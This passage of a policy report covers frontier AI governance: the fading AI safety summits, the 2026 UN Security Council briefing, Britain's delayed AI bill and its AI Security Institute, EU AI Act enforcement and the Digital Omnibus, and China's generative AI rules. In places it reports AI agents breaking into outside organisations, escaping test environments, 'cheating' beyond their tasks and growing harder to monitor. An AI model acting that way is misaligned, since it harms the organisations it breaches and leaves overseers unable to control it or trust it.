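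The decline began gradually, before Paris. At Seoul, China was no longer among the signatories and safety already shared the agenda with other topics. The return of the United States and Britain in New Delhi did not restore what Paris had removed. American policy had also changed before the Paris summit. Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 three weeks earlier, and Vance would probably have found an agenda centred on safety even harder to accept. Some European leaders wanted lighter rules too. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that Emmanuel Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the presidents of France and the European Commission, both promised at Paris to cut red tape, although Macron argued that some regulation was necessary for public trust.

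The Paris summit was a clear setback for attention and stated intent, two of the four signs of political will. It removed no legal duty, because the summits had never created one. The most practical loss was the work on shared thresholds. If governments had agreed on even one, such as a defined level of help with a biological weapon, anyone could have compared a company's threshold with it, and legislators could have copied it into law. The summits also stopped setting deadlines on severe risks. Many companies missed the Paris deadline, but it gave the Midas Project a date to check them against.

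The International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the evidence on advanced AI, is one of three products of the summits that survived. According to a government statement to the UK Parliament, it began at Bletchley as a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and the full report followed in January 2025. The report gives governments a common account of the risks even when they disagree about policy, but it does not require anyone to act on it.

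The network of safety institutes is similarly limited. Institutes can learn a great deal from testing models, but they depend heavily on developers' cooperation, as the trouble over access after Bletchley showed. Ten countries and the EU agreed at Seoul to develop the network, and ministers planned to share test data and write common testing guidelines.

The safety frameworks have gone furthest towards binding law. Some companies had them before Seoul, but the commitments spread the practice and gave it a common outline. Stelling and colleagues note that companies can now show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give such a framework to the AI Office. California's frontier AI act makes a framework compulsory for large developers, although what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Legislatures have thus made a summit promise partly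 enforceable, but the strength of the duty depends on what companies put in their own frameworks.

### The Security Council briefing of September 2026

France brought the larger danger back to an international forum on 23 September 2026, when it convened the UN Security Council to discuss AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, spoke. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that his company would slow down as much as necessary to make its releases safe, but that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company". He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also proposed common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, which is very close to what the ministers at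 Seoul had planned more than two years earlier.

*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio went further and called for the licensing of frontier AI. Licensing could let regulators hold back a model if its developer needed the licence before training or releasing it.

The American government rejected that approach. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Council that international bodies should share best practices and not establish "a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks and closer international cooperation. Unlike a summit, the Security Council can adopt decisions that bind states, but the United States and China can each veto them. The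 two governments were meanwhile discussing their own notification system for serious AI incidents, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

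## The United Kingdom's delayed frontier AI bill and its renamed institute

Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and set up the first government institute for testing frontier models, but it has no law on those models. The Labour Party promised one before winning the July 2024 general election. By the start of December 2026 it had not introduced a bill, and British officials could test new American models only if the companies, and sometimes the White House, agreed.

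### A promise and its postponements

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The new government made a vaguer commitment in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans. It would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but the speech listed no AI bill.

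A bill still seemed close in November 2024, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that a main aim was to make binding the companies' voluntary agreements to submit frontier models for government testing before deployment. This was a modest plan, since the companies had already agreed to the testing.

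Ministers first postponed the bill in February 2025. Anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that it would not be published before the summer because ministers wanted to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons technology committee, said her committee had asked the science minister whether J. D. Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of European regulation explained the delay. The timing supports the sources' account. Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement that same month, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer's AI plan, released in January, hardly mentioned safety.

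Copyright was the next reason for the delay. In June 2025 the British press reported that ministers now wanted a broader bill, which would also cover AI companies' use of copyrighted work and would have to wait for the next parliamentary session. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, copyright had already dominated the last stages of another government bill, on the use of data, as the two Houses sent it back and forth. Combining the two subjects meant that a rule for a few AI developers had to wait until a dispute involving the country's publishers, musicians and film-makers was settled.

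By the winter ministers had stopped promising a date for the bill. In a written answer to the Lords in November 2025, Baroness Lloyd said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", but that existing rules already regulated AI (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). When an MP asked for the bill's timetable in January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Nine days later Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, praised Britain's "pragmatic approach on regulation" and its avoidance of "unnecessary red tape" (*Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026)).

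The growth argument has some force, because Britain wants American companies to invest there. But the figure Jackson cites for the cost of delay, more than £150 billion, comes from a Microsoft report and is based on a five-year delay in rolling out AI. Requiring a few developers to submit models for testing would have nowhere near that large an effect.

A new session of Parliament began in May 2026, again without an AI bill. In July a minister answered a Lords question about AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth Bill" and the AI Security Institute's work, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

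Andy Burnham replaced Starmer that month and gave the AI minister a seat in Cabinet, but he did not bring forward the bill either. The next King's Speech is not expected before late 2027, according to Mondaq. Governments can introduce bills that they did not announce in a King's Speech, so Burnham would not have to wait until then.

### What AISI does and what its new name changed

AISI tests advanced models, mostly before release, and studies how to make them safer. Its researchers have examined, for example, what they call cheating, when a model acts outside its task or breaks its rules. They found that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve, according to Mondaq (2026). In December 2025, Narayan described the institute's role as building "an evidence base" on such risks (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

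In February 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new team on criminal misuse, to be run with the Home Office. Jackson reports that some people saw the change as a move away from caution and towards the national interest.

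The new name probably changed less than those critics feared. AISI has kept working on the risk that people will lose control of AI systems, the part of the old safety agenda that sounds least like ordinary security work. In a letter to Burnham in November 2026, it warned that companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement much closer. It added that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*.

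Renaming AISI did not change its legal position, and it still has no power to demand a model. Some experts have wanted to keep it out of regulation. In 2024 a Tony Blair Institute report argued that AISI should be independent and focus on science, and that the government should resist calls to make it a regulator, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. This separation makes sense because a company may be franker with a scientist than with an official who can fine it. But some other authority then needs the power to act on what the scientists find, and Britain has not created one.

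### How AISI lost access to new American models

The weakness of the voluntary arrangement became clear on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The week before, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release. In June, the US government had briefly restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models. British officials told the Financial Times they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

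Anthropic's explanation was that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, relayed this in a letter to the chair of the Commons business committee, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which the companies launched on 22 September. An American official said Washington wanted time to secure its own systems before its partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

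That is an understandable precaution with a model that can break into computer networks, but it leaves Britain exposed to the model for longer, with less knowledge of what it can do.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was again testing the latest models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) attributes this to work with developers and the American government, while LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* credits Narayan's lobbying. The threat of a law may also have helped. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that in September British officials told AI companies that they expected to see new models in full, and that the government might legislate otherwise.

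The interruption lasted six weeks at most. But three weeks had passed since the launch of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and testing is less useful after a launch because the developer can no longer fix problems before they reach customers. Nothing prevents the White House from making the same request again.

A British statute would have solved only part of this problem. It could have required companies to let AISI test any frontier model before they offered it in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have had to choose in September between serving British customers and complying with the White House's request. But the statute could not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to organisations in the United States.

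The episode also weakens one of the arguments for waiting. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, thinks Britain stays close to American AI policy partly because AISI has special access to American models. Britain lost that access even though it had passed no law that could offend Washington. Defenders of the policy could reply that the access returned within weeks because relations were good.

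### A superintelligence ban and a kill switch

In the same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single regulator. It noted in its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the proposed law would impose duties along the whole supply chain that increase with the level of risk, and would ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques. It would look more like the EU's AI Act than the narrow bill Labour had promised.

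Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs that committee, also introduced his own, much stricter bill on 8 September. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence in Britain. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or displace the human authorities responsible.

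This definition avoids the weakness of a compute threshold but is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can be sure that a system can evade the authorities until someone has built and tested it. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources that developers could use to build such a system. Its practical effect would depend mostly on how officials defined those precursors.

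*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham to support the bill. The government declined, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower measures on national security.

The bill had little chance without government support. Sobel introduced it under a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law but does not guarantee the bill any time afterwards. The Commons takes such bills in turn on the few Fridays it reserves for them, and if MPs do not reach one, a single objection is enough to stop it that day. The second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November 2026. It is unclear whether MPs reached it, but the measures Burnham announced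 at the end of the month did not include a ban.

Members of the House of Lords tried another route by proposing amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill already before Parliament. The amendments would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system as a last resort if there were a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The minister could therefore stop the use of an AI system, but not its training or release elsewhere.

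The government rejected them. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere (Mondaq, 2026). That is true, and a copy of a model on a foreign server would keep running. But it is a weak reason to refuse a power over data centres in Britain, because a dangerous system may be running in them or an attack may depend on them.

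### The speech of 12 October

Narayan set out the government's alternative in a speech on 12 October. He said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. The government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it to better protect essential services such as hospitals against AI systems that escape human control. It would also look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

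The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the announcement contained no new power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The official text supports this objection, since it promises only to "explore" and "look at" possibilities for new law. The underlying bill is aimed at essential services, data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computer systems. They would have to follow security rules and report serious attacks within 24 hours. Under the bill as it stands, a hospital would have to report that an AI agent had broken into its network, but the agent's developer would have no duty.

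Ministers could still change this by amendment. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Muncaster (2026) reports that Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks said the value of incident reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined an incident. She added that companies often take months to discover what their agents have done, so a duty to report would achieve little unless companies also had to monitor their agents.

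### Ten gaps in British law

On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which de Zoete had written to, published the fullest account of what Britain lacks. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps and proposes to fill them through an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

The first gap is that nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or where the risk thresholds lie. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee wants ministers to set the limits because they answer to Parliament, and it wants AISI to supply the technical evidence. Governments planned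 to agree on such thresholds after the Seoul summit but never did.

Five of the gaps concern evidence. The state has no legal right of access to models. Developers do not have to get their safety claims independently verified or produce a safety assessment before releasing a high-risk system. They have no general duty to report incidents or near misses. Employees who want to raise concerns are poorly protected, and former staff told the committee about contracts and financial penalties that discourage speaking out. The proposed law would require developers of designated high-risk systems to substantiate their claims and open those systems to independent evaluators. It would also require a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially.

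Another three concern the power to act. Britain has few controls on how companies train models, contain them during tests and use them internally, although several of the agent incidents of 2026 happened during testing. No authority can restrict or halt a deployment. Britain also has too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models, which anyone can download and copy. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause dangerous training and tests, delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend a service already in use.

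The remaining gap is liability. Someone harmed by an AI system may not know whether to claim against the developer, the company that adapted the model or the business that used it. The committee asks ministers to clarify who is responsible and give people a practical way to get compensation.

If Parliament enacted all of this, British regulators could restrict the training, release and use of models. That goes well beyond Kyle's bill, which was mainly about submitting models for tests. Separating the regulator from AISI also seems sensible, because the institute could keep its scientific role while another body made the decisions that companies resent.

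The brake would have limited reach, as the committee recognises. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so a British ban would keep a model from British customers but would not stop its release elsewhere. Even that would be difficult for open-weight models, because British users could download them from abroad. The brake would work best on companies that want to sell to British banks, hospitals and government departments, and only if losing that market cost them more than complying.

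By convention governments reply to select committee reports within two months, so a formal answer would be due in mid-January 2027.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He quoted AISI's view that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though AISI remained "highly uncertain". He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Budget had also provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences.

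Burnham's main proposal was for the G20, a group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The compact would rest on four principles: people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good. The G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

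The committee also demands incident reporting and independent checks, but Burnham did not propose to write them into British law. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. His office described only one new amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would commit the government to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover the government's own services.

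A compact that included the United States and China would be worth far more than a British statute because it would cover nearly all frontier developers, but it is also much less likely. The G20 works by consensus and cannot make binding law, and Trump told the UN in September that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. Burnham has kept Britain out of a declaration led by Finland and Norway that calls for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, though more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, support it. He said his G20 plan would bring such initiatives together.

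The Commons committee also favours an international agreement. It has asked for evidence on a global AI safety convention, which Britain would pursue during its presidency. It wants ministers to publish their negotiating aims, including an assessment of the options for a treaty, within three months. But it insists that negotiations must not delay safeguards at home. If ministers wait for the Manchester summit to legislate, more than three years will have passed since Labour made its promise.

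## The European Union's AI Act: delayed in part, enforced in part

The European Union already has the kind of law that British ministers kept postponing. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Between those dates the EU postponed another large part of the Act, which shows that weakening political will can delay a law even after it has passed.

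### Duties on models with systemic risk

The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of these models must address risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

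The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. A model with 100 billion parameters exceeds the Act's threshold after about 17 trillion training tokens. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

The threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the computing power suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so trimming the training data to stay just under 10^25 may not avoid the duties. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months.

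A provider of such a model must also evaluate it, which includes trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into specific steps. Signatories promise, for example, to make a first report within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. They also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, with some exceptions.

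OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act, so Meta has the same duties as signatories and must show by other means that it has met them. Signing gives less protection than companies might expect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the Code has "limited legal effect" and does not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the law. The Code is mainly useful to companies because it tells them in advance what the AI Office considers adequate.

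### What the Commission can do to a developer

Until August 2026 the Commission could not penalise a developer for breaking these rules. It can now demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

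The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

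This power lets the Commission restrain developers, but it will usually have to act after a model's release, because developers do not need a licence or the AI Office's approval to put a model on the market. Officials who suspect that a new model is dangerous have to gather evidence and justify an order while customers may already be using the model. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

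The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel through which AI companies' employees and contractors can give it evidence. Businesses that build products on another company's model can also complain if they suspect that its provider has broken the rules. Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, so someone harmed by a frontier model cannot use it to report that the developer neglected its risk assessment.

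### Four months of questions

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

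All the companies replied to these requests, though there is some doubt about whether they had to. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office supervises finished AI systems, companies do not have to answer a simple request, although they can be fined for a false answer. The separate rules for general-purpose models allow fines for failing to comply with a request, so an answer was probably required despite the title.

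The Commission sharpened its public statements after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

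In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. On 6 November the Office sent them a second round of questions. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

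Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission needed to question the companies again because their incident reports did not give a complete picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Britain's plans for incident reporting face the same difficulty.

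Virkkunen still described formal investigations as a possibility, so the October reports of an investigation seem to have referred to requests for information. By the start of December the Commission had announced no fine, no evaluation of its own and no restriction on any frontier model. Four months is a short time in European enforcement, and information requests are the normal first step. But the Commission has not yet used any power that would make a developer withhold or withdraw a model.

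It may first have to settle whether the Act applied to the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers agents that escaped from a test. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

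The Commission's reading makes sense given the Act's purpose, since the harm to an outside company is the same whether or not the model was for sale. The lawyers have the more natural reading of the text, because a developer that loses control of a model has not offered it to anyone. Even if the Commission is right, the duty its official describes would begin only after the escape, when the most useful precaution, a secure test environment, has already failed. The companies' promises under the Code cover a model's development as well as its release, so they may give the AI Office a better basis for asking about containment, but only at companies that signed.

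### The liability directive and the Digital Omnibus

The EU first retreated on the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems sue for compensation. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke at the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected, but the Commission could withdraw it without a vote.

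A revised directive on defective products, which covers software, partly makes up for the withdrawn proposal. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not cover some losses that the proposal might have helped people recover, such as damage from discrimination.

Pressure to delay the Act itself grew that summer. In an open letter in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Regnier replied that there would be no pause. Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, had also called for a pause, and Mario Draghi, who had written the EU's main report on competitiveness, wanted to pause the high-risk rules. In November the French and German governments backed a one-year delay for those rules. More than 100 civil-society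 groups opposed the Commission's wider plans to loosen digital law because they saw the plans as a rollback of fundamental rights.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. This one postponed most duties on high-risk systems, both stand-alone systems such as hiring software and systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

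| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
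| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay will have a lasting effect on some products, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly. The company can keep selling new units of the same model, so a hiring system first sold in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

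The Omnibus also strengthened some enforcement powers. The AI Office gained sole authority over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which should include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For these systems, it can inspect a company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. The new ban on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images took effect on time, and that day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

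One change slightly weakened the rules on frontier models by removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU through an implementing act.

### Eight months and several votes

President Trump cancelled Executive Order 14110 with his signature alone, but postponing part of the AI Act required the agreement of the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments in the Council. It took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to the amendment's entry into force.

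The Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026, and its negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reports that the responsible committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions. The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to apply.

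This procedure gave the law's defenders some advantages. If negotiators had failed to agree by August, the original duties would have taken effect, so anyone who wanted a delay had to build a majority before then. The Commission had also wanted the high-risk duties to start once technical standards were available, or by final cut-off dates at the latest. The legislators adopted fixed dates instead, which leaves the Commission less discretion.

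But the procedure did not protect the high-risk duties for long. Only about 9 percent of the members who took part in the final vote opposed the package. The proposal alone gave companies a reason to stop preparing for August 2026, even though that date was still law.

### Why the frontier duties kept their dates

The official explanation for the delay is that the high-risk rules were not ready. The technical standards companies were supposed to rely on were late, and many governments had not set up the authorities that would supervise those companies. The rules for general-purpose models, by contrast, had a finished Code and a single enforcer. This explains much of the delay, but it excuses the Commission less, because the guidance that could have replaced the missing standards was also late.

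Another explanation is lobbying. The high-risk duties affect banks, employers and manufacturers throughout Europe, while the systemic-risk duties fall on a few companies, most of them American. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into machinery law, which fits this account. But lobbying alone cannot explain the pattern. The July letter asked for a pause on general-purpose models too, and the American government had lobbied against the Code in spring 2025. Neither effort succeeded on frontier models.

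The order of events probably also mattered. The duties on general-purpose models were already in force when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and the largest developers had publicly agreed to follow the Code. Suspending those duties would have released companies from obligations they had already accepted, whereas the high-risk duties had not yet taken effect. The agent incidents cannot explain the choice, because the attack on Hugging Face happened in July 2026, after the Council's final vote.

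Before December 2027, legislators could again face pressure to delay the high-risk duties. In the Omnibus, they told the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time "to avoid further delays", but the new dates have no more legal protection than the old ones.

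## China's AI rules from 2023 to 2026

China had binding rules on generative AI a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force, and it has not revoked or postponed any of the main ones since. Its regulators can keep a chatbot from the public until they approve it, which British and American regulators cannot do. But they use this power mostly to control what chatbots say. The Chinese texts that deal with weapons and loss of control are mainly non-binding guidance.

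| Instrument | Date | What must happen before release | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | In force 15 August 2023 | Providers of public services that could sway opinion complete a security assessment and file with the regulator | Warning, order to correct, suspension of the service, or penalties under other laws |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, revised September 2025 | Nothing compulsory | Nothing |
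| Labelling measures | In force 1 September 2025 | Providers build in visible and hidden labels; app stores check for them | Penalties under other laws |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments | In force 1 January 2026 | No new duty for AI developers | Higher fines for breaking existing security duties, up to 10 million yuan |
| Measures on humanlike AI services | In force July 2026 | A security assessment, in the December 2025 draft | Warning, order to correct or suspension, in the same draft |

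### The interim measures of 2023

The central rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the measures with six other bodies, including the ministries of public security and of science.

The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, providers must keep content in line with "socialist core values", protect personal data, label what their systems generate and handle complaints. If a system produces illegal content, the provider must remove it, adjust the model and report the matter to the authorities.

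Article 17 requires a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. In practice this covers almost any chatbot open to the public. Regulators can punish a breach under the country's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws provide no penalty, regulators can warn the provider, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

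The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, was much stricter than the final text. It required providers to ensure that generated content was "true and accurate", which no developer of language models could have promised. It gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final text requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and drops the three-month deadline and the separate fines. It also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

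That exemption matters for frontier safety because a Chinese company can train a very capable model and use it internally without filing anything. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for models still in development.

The government was open about its interest in growth. In Digital Policy Alert's translation, Article 1 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* begins with promoting the "healthy development" of generative AI, then turns to national security and the public interest.

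### How filing works

The filing procedure works much like licensing. The company first tests its model against a technical standard. It then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, list of blocked keywords, test questions and rules for staff who label training data. Officials question the model through a test account. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision and adds approved services to a public list. This can take months. Baidu, a large search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after receiving official approval.

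Companies that build an app on another company's filed model follow a lighter procedure. They register with the provincial office and must show users which model the app uses and that model's filing number.

The CAC's list grew from 302 services at the end of 2024 to 346 three months later and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Most of these are far from the frontier, because the duty to file depends on who can use a service, not on training compute. A provincial bank may have to file its customer assistant, but a developer does not have to file even the country's most powerful model if it keeps the model in-house.

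The standard explains what officials look for. A national committee on cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, published it in early 2024, and a national standard built on it has applied since November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight concern content that violates socialist core values, such as inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting separatism or spreading obscenity
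- nine concern discrimination
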